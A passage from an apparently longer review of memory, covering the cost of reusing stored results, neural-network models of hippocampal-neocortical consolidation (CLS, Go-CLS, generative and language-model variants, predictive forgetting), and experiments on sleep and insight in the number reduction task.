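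Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model absorbs, regardless of what that structure is about. In their comparison of text, chess and small images, text had the most epiplexity, while over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random. This result fits the observation that training on text transfers more widely than training on images, but it does not establish that the difference in epiplexity is the cause.

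Another problem with using epiplexity to judge an agent's notes is that its definition contains $X$ but no $W$, so a carefully invented diary could have as much epiplexity as a true one.

More epiplexity does not always mean better understanding. In a separate experiment with rule 54, some models could compute the intermediate rows instead of predicting the last one directly. Above a certain amount of compute, these models suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped, probably because they had found the simple rule and could run it step by step. An agent that replaced a hundred observations with the one rule behind them might show the same drop.

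### Reuse as saved computation

Once an agent has worked out that 8051 is 83 times 97, it can store the answer and look it up the next time, which computer scientists call memoization. Dasgupta and Gershman review evidence for this in humans from mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and judgements of probability. They also describe amortization, a form of memoization in which a neural network spreads the benefit of past computations across its weights.

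Memoization helps only when the same problem recurs, whereas amortization can also help with similar problems. In Dasgupta's account, a learner can collect many question-answer pairs and fit a function that maps questions to answers. For a new question, the function immediately gives a first guess that further computing can refine. Achille and Soatto (2025), whose work Finzi and colleagues summarise, make saved time central to their theory of learning. In the setting they study, past data shorten the time needed for new tasks, and the possible speed-up depends on how much information the old data and the new tasks share.

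Suppose a result takes 1,000 steps to compute and 10 to retrieve, and an agent needs it five times. Computing it afresh each time costs 5,000 steps. Computing it once and retrieving it four times costs 1,000 + 40, or 1,040. More generally, if computing costs $c$ steps, retrieval $r$ and storage $s$, then over $n$ uses the agent saves

$$(n-1)(c-r) - s.$$

With these numbers, storage pays for itself at the second use unless it costs more than 990 steps.

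The calculation is less favourable if the agent computes results before anyone asks for them. If it prepares a hundred such results overnight and visitors need only five of them, once each, it uses 100,000 steps plus 50 for retrieval, instead of the 5,000 it would have used by waiting. Preparing them could still be sensible if computing were more than twenty times cheaper at night, or if visitors could not wait. Failed searches also use steps. If every question starts with a 10-step search of the store, searching saves steps overall only when more than one search in a hundred finds a usable answer. Dasgupta similarly notes that storing and recovering a solution may not be worthwhile when the question is unlikely to come up again.

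### When a stored result misleads

A correct note can become wrong because the world changes. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be in either wing, and each month she has a 10 per cent chance of moving to the other. A note of her wing carries one bit of information about her current location on the day the agent writes it, about 0.53 bits a month later and 0.32 after two months. The data processing inequality applies here too. If each new state of the world depends on the past only through the state just before it, the note's information about the present can never increase, and rewriting the note cannot restore what it has lost.

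Stored conclusions can also remain in storage after the facts behind them have been corrected. The office agent concluded on Tuesday night that nobody could visit Ana on Friday. If she writes on Wednesday that she has moved to the south wing, an agent that reasons from its updated log will send Friday's visitor to the right place, but one that retrieves its old conclusion will turn the visitor away. The agent could avoid this error by storing, with each conclusion, a list of the entries it depends on, and discarding the conclusion when any of them changes. That would not help if Ana moved without telling anyone, but then reasoning from the log would also give the wrong answer. The factors of 8051 can be stored without such a list because they never change.

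Amortization is harder to correct because there may be no separate entry to discard. Dasgupta argues that shortcuts learned from frequent questions work well on similar questions and fail on unusual ones. Suppose a medical test detects 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, 90 per cent of positive results are correct, and a doctor there might reasonably learn to treat every positive result as a diagnosis. If the doctor moves to a screening programme where one person in a hundred is ill, only about 8 per cent of positive results are correct, so the shortcut is usually wrong. Dasgupta proposes that this kind of reuse explains several human biases, including the doctor's mistake here, neglect of base rates.

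The risk of error can go into the same calculation as the savings. If a stored result has a probability $p$ of being wrong when the agent uses it, and each error costs $E$ steps to repair, reuse is cheaper than computing a correct answer afresh when

$$r + pE < c.$$

If, as before, using the stored result takes 10 steps and recomputing it takes 1,000, and an error takes 20,000 steps to repair, the agent should stop relying on the stored result once the chance that it is wrong reaches about one in twenty.

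## Computational models of consolidation in the brain

A brain has to remember particular events and also learn general patterns that apply to new ones. Researchers have built computer models of how consolidation might connect the two. In most of these models, one network represents the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and records each experience immediately. Another represents the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and learns gradually from replays of those records.

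A simulation can show that a mechanism would be enough to produce some feature of memory, but not that brains use it, because a different mechanism might produce the same feature. For example, people with hippocampal damage often lose recent memories and keep old ones. Several models reproduce this pattern, though they are based on different theories of what consolidation is for.

### Complementary learning systems

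In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that a new memory begins as changes to connections in the hippocampus. These changes allow the hippocampus to reinstate the memory in the neocortex, and each reinstatement slightly changes the connections there. This would explain why an old memory can survive the loss of the hippocampus, since it rests on many small changes accumulated in the neocortex.

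The theory needs a fast store because some things must be learned immediately. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of someone who meets a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place from then on. The hippocampus gives each experience its own small set of active neurons, even when two experiences are similar, a process called pattern separation. In the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus most specialised for this, only about 0.5 to 1 per cent of neurons are active at a time, so two memories share few of them. The hippocampus also strengthens the connections among the active neurons, so that part of the pattern can later bring back the rest. This process, called pattern completion, is why the sight of the watering hole recalls the lion.

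A system that stores memories separately does not capture what they have in common. The neocortex uses overlapping patterns for similar things, so what it learns about one carries over to others. But it has to learn slowly, because each experience is only one sample of the world and small adjustments average over many samples. The best change to any one connection also depends on all the others, which are not yet a useful guide early in learning.

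During rest or sleep, the hippocampus replays a new experience to the neocortex, interleaved with other experiences. After enough replays, the neocortex can retrieve the memory without the hippocampus. Recordings from rodents confirm that replay occurs, but researchers don't yet know which older memories the brain mixes in. The hippocampus might replay everything recent or only related events, or the neocortex might produce suitable patterns from its own knowledge.

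Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that replay favours rewarding or surprising events. A child who knows many friendly dogs and then meets an aggressive one would benefit from replaying that meeting disproportionately often, because memories of friendly dogs would otherwise outweigh it. The neocortex would then learn from a sample biased towards such events. The researchers suggest that this process can get out of control, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, where repeated reactivation may make one event dominant.

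### Why interleaving prevents interference

A network with three weights can show the problem. It predicts whether a bird can fly by adding a weight for being a bird to a weight for the species. A sum of 1 means the bird can fly, and 0 means it can't. At the start, the bird weight is 1 and the canary and penguin weights are 0, so the network predicts that both species can fly, which is right for canaries but wrong for penguins.

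Suppose the network now trains on penguins alone. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error, so the bird weight and the penguin weight change by the same amount. They end at 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct answer of 0. But the prediction for canaries has dropped from 1 to 0.5, although the network has received no new information about canaries. Learning more slowly would not help, because smaller steps lead to the same final weights.

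If training alternates between penguins and canaries, each canary trial corrects the damage from the penguin trials. The weights settle at 2/3 for birds, 1/3 for canaries and −2/3 for penguins, and the network predicts both species correctly. For a bird species not in its training, it predicts 2/3. With ten flying species in the training instead of one, that prediction rises to 11/12, so a wider mix also protects the general rule.

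Slow learning and interleaving therefore serve different purposes. Everyday experience does not reliably interleave examples such as canaries and penguins, and in the theory, hippocampal replay compensates for this. Engineers use the same remedy when they mix old data into new training.

### Information that fits what the learner knows

The original theory implied that consolidation takes a long time, perhaps decades in humans. Experiments with rats then suggested that it could take as little as two days if the new information fitted a schema, an organised body of knowledge the animals already had. McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, returned to the 1995 simulations, which had demonstrated interference only with new information that contradicted what the network had already learned.

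Kumaran and colleagues describe the new simulations, in which the network first learned about individual animals, such as that a canary is a bird and can fly, and that a salmon is a fish and can swim. It then learned about an unfamiliar animal, X. When X was a bird that could fly, the network learned quickly without harming its existing knowledge. When X was a bird that could swim but not fly, the network learned much more slowly, and training on X had to be interleaved with training on the familiar animals.

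The learning rate was equally small for both items, yet the weights changed much more for the consistent one. A chain of two connections shows how this can happen. If the output is $b \times a \times x$, gradient descent changes $a$ by an amount proportional to $b$. If earlier learning has made $b$ equal to 1, $a$ changes ten times as fast as it would if $b$ were 0.1. The network therefore learns a new item faster when it can use existing connections than when the item contradicts them and the network has to rebuild them.

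Kumaran and colleagues amended the theory accordingly. In their version, how fast the neocortex learns depends on existing knowledge, and slow learning is necessary only for information that conflicts with that knowledge. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because researchers have to specify in advance how well a piece of information fits. It also predicts that the neocortex will learn a false statement that fits a schema as quickly as a true one.

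They also changed the theory's account of where inference takes place. The original version left generalisation to the neocortex, but people can connect related experiences within a single session, before slow learning could have had much effect. In the REMERGE model, the hippocampus keeps its memories separate but feeds what it retrieves back in as a new cue. For example, two facts in Varga and Manns's experiment link apple seeds to pips and pips to cyanide. A question about apple seeds and cyanide activates both memories, both activate "pips", and "pips" strengthens both in turn, until the whole chain is active.

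The model derives this knowledge during recall, without consolidation. If people made more such inferences after a night's sleep, that would therefore not show that the neocortex had absorbed the facts. Replay may only have strengthened the separate memories in the hippocampus, an interpretation Kumaran and colleagues prefer for several of the sleep findings.

### Go-CLS: consolidating only what generalises

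Complementary learning systems theory explains how the neocortex can absorb experience safely, but not how much it should absorb. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that too much replay can make a learner worse at handling new cases. They call their theory Go-CLS (generalization-optimized complementary learning systems).

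Their model has a teacher, a notebook and a student. The teacher is the environment, a fixed network that turns a list of $N$ input numbers $x$ into an output:

$$y = \bar{w}x + \varepsilon.$$

The weights $\bar{w}$ are the predictable part of experience and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio compares their variances,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 1.$$

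The notebook stands for the hippocampus. It is a Hopfield network, which can restore a whole stored pattern from a fragment or even from random activity, and it records each example, noise included, after a single exposure. The student stands for the neocortex. It has the same form as the teacher, with weights $w$ that start at zero. In every round of replay, the notebook reactivates 100 stored examples at random, and the student changes its weights by

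$$\Delta w = \eta\left(\tilde{Y}\tilde{X}^{T} - w\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^{T}\right),$$

where $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the replayed inputs and outputs and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change is zero once the student's predictions $w\tilde{X}$ match the replayed outputs.

Sun and colleagues measured the student's average squared error on the stored examples and, separately, on new examples from the same teacher. Given how they scaled the inputs, the expected error on new examples is

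$$E = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar{w}_i - w_i)^2.$$

One simulation used 100 inputs and 100 stored examples with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 4, so the signal variance was 0.8 and the noise variance 0.2. An untrained student has an expected error of 1, and a student with exactly the teacher's weights would still have an error of 0.2. As replay continued, the error on stored examples kept falling, but the error on new examples fell at first and then rose.

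The update rule explains the turn. The stored inputs cover some combinations of the 100 input numbers well and others hardly at all. Let $\lambda$ measure how well they cover a given combination, with 1 as the average. After $t$ rounds, the student's expected squared weight error for that combination is approximately

$$0.8\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t} + \frac{0.2}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\eta\lambda t}\right)^2.$$

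The left-hand term is what the student has yet to learn, and the right-hand term is the noise it has absorbed. With the learning rate of 0.015 that Sun and colleagues used, the error for a well-covered combination with $\lambda = 1$ falls from 0.8 to about 0.2 within 300 rounds. For a badly covered one with $\lambda = 0.01$, the error also starts at 0.8 but approaches 20 over many thousands of rounds. Most of the useful learning therefore happens early, while the damage from noise builds up later.

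Without noise, the right-hand term disappears and replay can continue indefinitely. At an SNR of 0.05, where the data are nearly all noise, even a little consolidation can do harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that a brain should consolidate a memory only as far as doing so improves generalisation. The student then reproduces the original examples imperfectly, but the notebook still stores them. The notebook alone predicts new cases badly, because a new input is rarely close to any stored one.

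*New theory better explains how the brain stores memories* (2023), from Janelia, where part of the work was done, says that consolidation on this view creates a new memory that generalises from earlier ones rather than copying them. The new memory is derived knowledge, because all the evidence was in the notebook from the beginning and the student's weights put it into a form that works for new cases. The student's design also helped a good deal, since it was built to represent exactly the kind of rule that the teacher followed.

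In Sun and colleagues' model, a student network learns from a teacher that represents the world. When the teacher followed a rule too complex for the student, or used inputs the student could not observe, the part the student could not model had the same effect as noise. How much of an experience is worth consolidating therefore depends on the learner as well as the world.

A learner also needs a way to tell when to stop replaying memories. It could hold back a tenth of them as a test set, replay the rest, and stop when its error on the test set begins to rise. It could also estimate how predictable the material is from how fast it learns at the start. Sun and colleagues would be surprised if brains set aside memories for testing, but a customer-service agent could easily do so. It could check its seven-day rule against requests it had not used to write the rule.

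Sun and colleagues' criterion for consolidation is predictability, which is different from detail or frequency. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is arbitrary but perfectly reliable, so it should consolidate fully. A girl who spends a day at a lake with her father should consolidate the fact that fresh strawberries taste sweet, but not the coincidence that his shirt was the same colour, which can stay in the hippocampus as part of her memory of the day. The theory also implies that frequently heard falsehoods should consolidate less than a rare remark from a wise source, though Sun and colleagues add that this would not hold if brains roughly estimate predictability from frequency.

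Removing the notebook from the model simulates hippocampal damage. For predictable material, the loss is greater for recent memories than for old ones, as in the classic pattern, but for unpredictable material it is equally severe at all ages, because nothing has moved to the student. Go-CLS can accommodate both patterns, and studies of amnesia have found both. But nobody knows how to measure the predictability of the experiences in those studies, so the fit depends on assumptions that, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, may be wrong. A proper test would deliberately vary predictability and measure how much consolidates. The theory also does not specify which brain mechanism would regulate consolidation.

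### Learning to reconstruct whole scenes

The student in Go-CLS predicts a single number, whereas the one in Spens and Burgess (2024), *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, learns to reproduce entire images. The hippocampus is again a type of Hopfield network. Spens and Burgess stored 10,000 pictures in it, each of a simple coloured room with an object inside. When they fed it random noise, it returned stored pictures. They used 10,000 of these replays to train the student, a variational autoencoder that represents the neocortex.

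An autoencoder is trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers (here 20), called latent variables, and then rebuild the input from them. In a variational autoencoder, training also keeps the latent variables close to a standard distribution, so that new combinations of values still produce plausible pictures.

The network gained several abilities from learning to reconstruct. A simple classifier, trained on 200 examples, could read the object's shape from the latent variables, and its accuracy rose as consolidation went on. Spens and Burgess treat this as a basic form of semantic memory. The network could also complete analogies by arithmetic. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the latent variables of three stored scenes, then

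$$A + (B - C)$$

applies to $A$ whatever distinguishes $B$ from $C$. Where that difference was a change from a red cylinder to a blue cube, the network produced a picture of the scene in $A$ with the same change made. Points between two stored scenes gave intermediate scenes, and random points within a category gave new members of it, which is how the model imagines.

The network has derived the structure of the collection of rooms it has seen, such as the fact that an object's shape and colour vary independently of the wall behind it. An imagined room with a blue cube is consistent with that structure, but it is not evidence that such a room ever existed.

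Reliance on common structure also distorts memories. When Spens and Burgess tested their model on handwritten digits, the recalled digits were more typical than the originals, and examples of the same digit became more alike. Pictures taken from unusually near or far shifted towards the normal view when recalled. The shift from a close-up to a wider view matches the boundary extension that Michaelian cites.

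In an extended version of the model, the hippocampus stores the latent variables and only the details that the neocortical network predicted badly. Someone who sees a strange animal in a forest would store the animal in detail and the forest as little more than the idea of a forest. Raising the threshold for what counts as badly predicted saves space but makes recall less accurate. Because the stored record already depends on general knowledge, errors can appear immediately, before consolidation. People who study a list of related words often recall another related word that was not on it. The extended model also reproduced this well-known error, which was more likely with longer lists, as it is in people.

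Spens and Burgess describe their networks as illustrative. The autoencoder learns by backpropagation, a biologically implausible method that sends error signals back through the network. They also assumed, but did not simulate, that the hippocampus discards a memory once the neocortex can rebuild it. They trained the model on one fixed collection, so old memories did not need protection from new ones. Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same pairing of networks to continual learning in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*.

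### Compressed memories and a language model

People experience events in sequence, which a model of single pictures does not capture. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026), Spens and Burgess replace the autoencoder with a language model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents and puts the relevant ones into a language model's context. In their model, the hippocampus is the store, the neocortex is the language model, and working memory is the context. They add compression, which shortens the stored records, and consolidation, which trains the language model on those records.

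The study used 500 five-sentence stories and the language model Mistral 7B. The system encodes each story's gist as a single vector that takes up one token of context. It scores each phrase by how unlikely it is under the language model, given the gist, and can also store the least likely phrases. For a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium, it stored the gist and the fact that she napped on the way. The language model rebuilt the rest and added that her favourite part was the shark tank, which the story did not mention. Across the 500 stories, storing more made recall more accurate but the records longer, and storing the gist with a few details gave intermediate accuracy and length.

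Spens and Burgess simulated consolidation by training the language model on its own reconstructions, so it learned an "approximation of an approximation". In one original story, Jane starts a new job, oversleeps on the first day and arrives an hour late. The version reconstructed from the gist alone kept the oversleeping but added that she got lost looking for the office, and this addition remained after consolidation. After learning many other stories, the model continued the same opening with Jane saving up to buy a house.

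Consolidation did add knowledge of what had happened. When asked why Jane was late, the model guessed a traffic delay before consolidation and afterwards answered that she had overslept. Its accuracy on 50 such questions improved. This knowledge was new to the model's weights, but the system as a whole already had the story in its hippocampal store.

The errors reflected the model's earlier training. Spens and Burgess trained copies of it on different subjects and then had each learn "The War of the Ghosts", a story that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used to show how people reshape unfamiliar material. The copy trained on health articles added a doctor who bandaged a wound, and the one trained on sport had the men play football. Another language model rated the stories as less concrete, detailed and specific after encoding, and still less so after consolidation. People's accounts of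 events in their own lives changed in the same direction when retold months later.

Mistral 7B had been trained on an enormous amount of text before it was given any of the 500 stories, so most of the general knowledge that filled the gaps did not come from replay. A separate simulation by Spens and Burgess avoids this problem by starting with an untrained network that has the design of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They trained it on walks through 100,000 small maps, each a three-by-three grid of places with random two-letter names. Given a new map where "sx" is north of "uq", "tp" is east of "sx" and "ec" is south of "tp", for example, the network could infer that "uq" is west of "ec". It could also do this on grids larger than any it was trained on.

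The network had learned the geometry that all the maps shared, although no single walk contained it. Combined with a store of recent memories, it could also answer questions that required more than one memory. For example, if one memory records going east from "ab" to "cd" and then south to "ef", and another records going west from "ef" to "gh", then "ab" is north of "gh". The two networks together did better on such problems than either did alone. But the store kept memories in full here, so the simulation does not show that the networks could make the same inferences from compressed memories.

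Spens and Burgess do not claim that language models mirror the brain. They point out that their model loses old stories more steeply than people lose memories, which suggests brains have some protection the model lacks. Compressed records also pose an unsolved problem, because only the neocortex can decode a gist vector, and the vector's meaning may change as the neocortex learns. An agent that stored its memories as vectors would face the same problem whenever its developers updated the model, whereas written notes would remain readable.

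### Consolidation as compression

*Why the Brain Consolidates* (Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues, 2026), which Burgess co-wrote, proposes that consolidation is "predictive forgetting", which removes from a memory whatever does not help to predict outcomes. Losing detail is then the purpose of consolidation, rather than a drawback, as it appears to be in the models of Spens and Burgess. For example, the lighting in a restaurant does little to predict how good the next meal there will be, so the neocortex can discard it, while the hippocampus may keep it.

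Their argument begins with a result from learning theory. Let $X$ be an input, $Z$ the stored representation of it and $Y$ the outcome to be predicted. The generalisation gap $\Delta$ is how much worse a learner does on new data than on its training data. Leaving out constants and minor factors, it satisfies

$$\Delta \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z \mid Y) + C}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ reflects how much the network that does the encoding has itself absorbed from them. The term $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ is the information that the memory holds about the input beyond what the outcome already reveals. Suppose a memory of a picture holds 20 bits, one of which settles whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The surplus is 19 bits. If consolidation discards 15 of them, the surplus is 4 and the limit on the gap is lower.

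A consolidation step turns $Z$ into a new representation $Z'$. It should reduce the surplus, or at least not add to it, so $I(X;Z' \mid Y)$ may be no larger than before. It should also keep nearly all the information that helps with prediction:

$$I(Y;Z) - I(Y;Z') \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for loss. The data processing inequality guarantees that the surplus will not grow if the step works on the stored memory alone. It does not guarantee that the useful information survives. And since the formula only limits the gap from above, a lower limit need not mean a smaller gap, so the simulations matter.

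In the simplest of these, a fixed network encoded images from five standard collections, and a classifier learned to label them. Another network, the refiner, then revised these encodings in a few steps without seeing the original images. Refinement improved accuracy and narrowed the generalisation gap. Stronger constraints during the original learning could also narrow the gap, but they lowered accuracy. Fountas and colleagues fairly describe the result as a "minimal existence proof".

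They also report that refinement increased the predictive information. This is strictly impossible, because the data processing inequality applies to $I(Y;Z)$ as well. They estimated the quantity from the classifier's error rate, so the increase was in the information that this classifier could use. That is a gain in derived knowledge, like factoring a stored number. Some of the gain may also have come from outside the stored memories, since the refiner had been trained on labelled images that were not used to train the classifier.

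Another simulation, by Fountas and colleagues, modelled sleep more directly. While "awake", a network encoded images faithfully. While "asleep", it generated an image from each stored memory and re-encoded it under stronger pressure to keep the code small. They then trained one classifier on the waking codes and another on the sleeping codes. With fewer than 64 latent variables, replay made little difference, because such a small code could not hold much noise anyway. With 256 or more, the classifier trained on waking codes memorised noise, and the one trained on sleeping codes did better on new images. Fountas and colleagues suppose that the neocortex is like the larger networks, in which case it would benefit more from consolidation than a smaller network would.

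They found a similar benefit in the language model Llama-3-8B on mathematical word problems. A small added network rewrote the model's cache, its internal record of text it has just read. Ordinary fine-tuning led to overfitting, while training the added network nearly closed the gap between old and new problems.

Fountas and colleagues go further and argue that brains must perceive and compress at different times. A faithful code has to keep nearly all the information in the input, $H(X)$. Its surplus is then at least $H(X) - I(X;Y)$, which is large in a noisy world, so no single code can be both faithful and free of surplus. The algebra is sound, but a brain could form two codes at the same time, one detailed and one compressed, and their own account has the hippocampus storing the details. Offline processing might still use fewer resources or work better, as in their simulations, but the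 proof does not show that it is necessary.

Predictive forgetting and Go-CLS both hold that the neocortex should not retain noise, but they give replay opposite roles. In Go-CLS, replay repeats the noise along with the signal, so a learner has to stop in time to avoid learning the noise. Fountas and colleagues propose that replay removes the noise, and they predict that disrupting replay would leave a learner overfitted. Go-CLS implies that blocking replay should do no harm when the material is almost entirely unpredictable, because the neocortex should not be learning from such material.

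## Behavioural experiments on sleep, rule discovery and distortion

Models of consolidation imply that a learner can gain general knowledge during sleep, and some also predict distorted memories. Psychologists have looked for both effects in people. In a typical experiment, all participants study the same material, some then sleep while others stay awake, and researchers compare how many in each group notice a rule, draw an inference or remember something that never happened.

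### The number reduction task

The best-known test of rule discovery is the number reduction task, which Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013) describe in *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, a review of their own experiments. Each trial shows a string of eight digits, each of which is 1, 4 or 9. Two equal digits give the same digit (4 and 4 give 4), and two different digits give the remaining one (1 and 9 give 4). Participants combine the first two digits to get the first answer, then combine each answer with the next digit in the string to get the next answer. The seventh answer is the solution.

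One example is the string 1 9 1 4 9 4 9 4. The first two digits, 1 and 9, give 4. That 4 and the third digit, 1, give 9. Then 9 and 4 give 1, 1 and 9 give 4, 4 and 4 give 4, 4 and 9 give 1, and finally 1 and 4 give 9. The seven answers are 4 9 1 4 4 1 9, and the solution is 9.

The last three answers, 4 1 9, are the previous three in reverse. The experimenters construct every string this way without telling the participants. The second answer therefore always matches the seventh, so anyone who notices can enter the second answer as the solution and skip the remaining five steps.

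This shortcut is an example of derived knowledge. If the second and seventh answers were unrelated, they would match about one time in three, and the chance of ten matches in a row would be about one in 59,000. Participants in the experiments below completed 60 or 90 trials before their break, so they had more than enough evidence to discover the rule. Some people who can't state the rule still enter the predictable last answers faster than the earlier ones, so the task can also detect what psychologists call implicit learning.

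### A night's sleep and the follow-up studies

Verleger and colleagues describe the original sleep experiment, which Wagner and colleagues published in 2004. Participants did 90 trials in a first session and up to 300 in a second. Three groups of 22 students had an eight-hour break between sessions. One group slept at night, one stayed awake at night, and one was awake during the day. Two more groups of 20 had no break, and one worked in the evening and the other in the morning.

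Thirteen of the 22 sleepers (59 per cent) discovered the rule, compared with five people in each of the other four groups (23 to 25 per cent). If the groups did not really differ, a result this uneven would occur less than 4 per cent of the time, below the conventional 5 per cent threshold for significance. The groups without a break did as well as the people who spent eight hours awake, so time away from the task was evidently not enough to improve discovery.

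The follow-up studies give less support. In one, 26 people worked through 432 trials of a shorter version of the task without a break, and six found the rule. The brain recordings of these six differed from those of the other 20 from the first block, so the roughly one-fifth of people who find the rule without sleep may approach the task differently from the start.

In another follow-up, 55 people slept for about three hours between sessions. Those who slept early in the night got more slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, and those who slept late got more rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. Nine of the 29 early sleepers and five of the 26 late sleepers found the rule, and neither rate was significantly above the rate in the 2004 study's waking groups. Verleger and colleagues suggest that being woken in the middle of the night was stressful and lowered the scores. That may be right, but the experiment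 had no waking group of its own.

Verleger and colleagues put more weight on the results for people who had already learned the rule implicitly. After early sleep, a fair number of them could use it knowingly, whereas after late sleep most stayed at the implicit stage. They infer that slow-wave sleep helps to turn implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. But the comparison has only 13 people in each group and is only just significant. Across both halves of the night, seven of the 26 people with implicit knowledge and seven of the 29 without it discovered the rule.

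### Naps with opposite results

Thomas Edison is said to have napped holding metal spheres that would fall and wake him with a fresh idea as soon as he dozed off. Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, tested this on 103 people. After 60 trials of the number reduction task, the participants rested for 20 minutes with their eyes closed and a bottle in hand. The researchers excluded 16 people who had already found the rule and grouped the other 87 by how deeply they had slept, distinguishing N1, the light sleep in which a night usually begins, from N2, the next, deeper stage.

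Of the 24 people who reached N1 but went no deeper, 20 (83 per cent) later discovered the rule. They had spent only about a minute in N1 on average. Among those who stayed awake, 15 of 49 (31 per cent) discovered it, as did 2 of the 14 (14 per cent) who reached N2. Lacaux and colleagues conclude that light sleep helps and that deeper sleep removes the benefit. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2004 experiment, in which the most successful group slept through the night and so had hours of deeper sleep.

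Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, tried to confirm the finding with a different task. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses beforehand. Participants saw clouds of moving dots, either orange or purple, and learned from feedback which of two buttons to press. For 350 trials, only the direction of movement indicated the correct button, and in the hardest trials so few dots moved together that people did little better than chance. After that, the colour also indicated the correct button, but nobody told the participants. Those who noticed could suddenly answer the hardest trials correctly.

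Of the 90 people tested, 15 noticed the rule before the nap and seven had unusable brain recordings, which left 68. The rule was discovered by 24 of 28 people (86 per cent) after N2, 14 of 22 (64 per cent) after N1 alone and 10 of 18 (56 per cent) without sleep. Löwe and colleagues had predicted that N1 would beat both waking and N2, but neither prediction held. N2 was significantly better than waking, which they had not predicted, but not significantly better than N1. Their paper's title therefore overstates the evidence, and the N2 effect needs its own preregistered test.

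Vickrey and Lerner returned to the digit task and a full night of sleep in *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (2023). They randomly assigned students to a day awake, a quiet night at home, or a night with pink noise, a steady sound strongest at low frequencies. Afterwards, 4 of 22 students who slept in quiet could state the rule, compared with 1 of 25 who slept with the noise and none of the 25 who stayed awake. The difference between quiet sleep and waking was not significant, even on a one-sided test for a benefit of sleep.

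Some of their participants used the shortcut without being able to describe it. Counting them as discoverers too, which is closer to the 2004 criterion, gives eight discoverers after quiet sleep, three after noise and four after waking. These differences were not significant either.

| Experiment | Task | N1 only | Deeper sleep | Awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Digits | – | 13 of 22 (full night) | 10 of 44 (two groups) |
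| Lacaux and colleagues | Digits | 20 of 24 | 2 of 14 (nap) | 15 of 49 |
| Löwe and colleagues | Dots | 14 of 22 | 24 of 28 (nap) | 10 of 18 |
| Vickrey and Lerner, rule stated | Digits | – | 4 of 22 (full night, quiet) | 0 of 25 |
| Vickrey and Lerner, shortcut used | Digits | – | 8 of 22 (full night, quiet) | 4 of 25 |

Experiments with other kinds of problem have not settled whether sleep helps people solve them. In *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (2021), a night's sleep helped people solve a video-game puzzle they had previously failed to solve. In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (2026), 4 of 20 people solved a riddle after staying awake, 1 of 20 after non-REM sleep and 5 of 44 after REM sleep.

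### What sleep may have contributed

The full-night comparisons on the digit task lean towards a benefit of sleep, although only the oldest is significant. The nap studies are weaker evidence about cause, because nobody assigned the participants to N1 or N2. People who doze lightly in a laboratory may differ from people who stay awake or fall fast asleep, and that difference could also affect how they approach the task. Lacaux and colleagues point out that only three of the 16 people who found the rule before the nap then had only N1 sleep, so light sleepers do not seem to be better at the task in general. This is reassuring, but 16 people is a small sample.

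The groups are also small. A result of 2 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 40 per cent, so Lacaux and colleagues' data do not show that people who reach N2 do worse than people who stay awake. The tasks also differ in ways that could matter. The digit task has explicit instructions and contains its hidden rule from the beginning, while participants in the dot task learned one strategy by trial and error and then had to switch to another.

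Practice after the break also makes these results harder to interpret. In Lacaux and colleagues' experiment, participants discovered the rule on average 94 trials into the second session, by which time they had seen more trials since the break than before it. In the dot task, only 50 trials before the nap contained the colour rule, and participants had 400 more afterwards in which they could still discover it for themselves. All the groups had the same opportunity to practise, so practice alone can't explain why one group did better. But sleep could either have helped people work out the rule or only made them more likely to notice it later.

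Löwe and colleagues speculate that sleep weakens connections in the brain, including those behind the strategy a person has been using, and so leaves something like a "clean slate". The person would then derive the rule while awake, largely from new trials, and sleep would have helped by loosening an old habit. If sleep had instead produced the rule itself, more people should have known it when they woke up. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking people for the rule on waking, before they see another trial.

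Sleep may not be necessary. Lacaux and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten minutes of quiet rest more than doubled the number of people who discovered the digit rule, compared with ten minutes of activity. Nobody checked whether the resting people stayed awake, so some may have dozed off briefly. But *Effects of wakeful rest on memory consolidation* (2025), a meta-analysis, describes growing evidence that quiet rest after learning improves memory.

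### Inferences from separately learned pairs

Tests of transitive inference ask for answers that participants have never practised. Participants learn that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats F, where each letter stands for an item such as a picture. Nobody tells them that the pairs form a ranking. They then choose between two items they have never seen together (B and D, C and E, or B and E). These pairs leave out A, which always won during training, and F, which always lost. The other four items each won against one neighbour and lost to the other, so remembering which items tended to win does not help.

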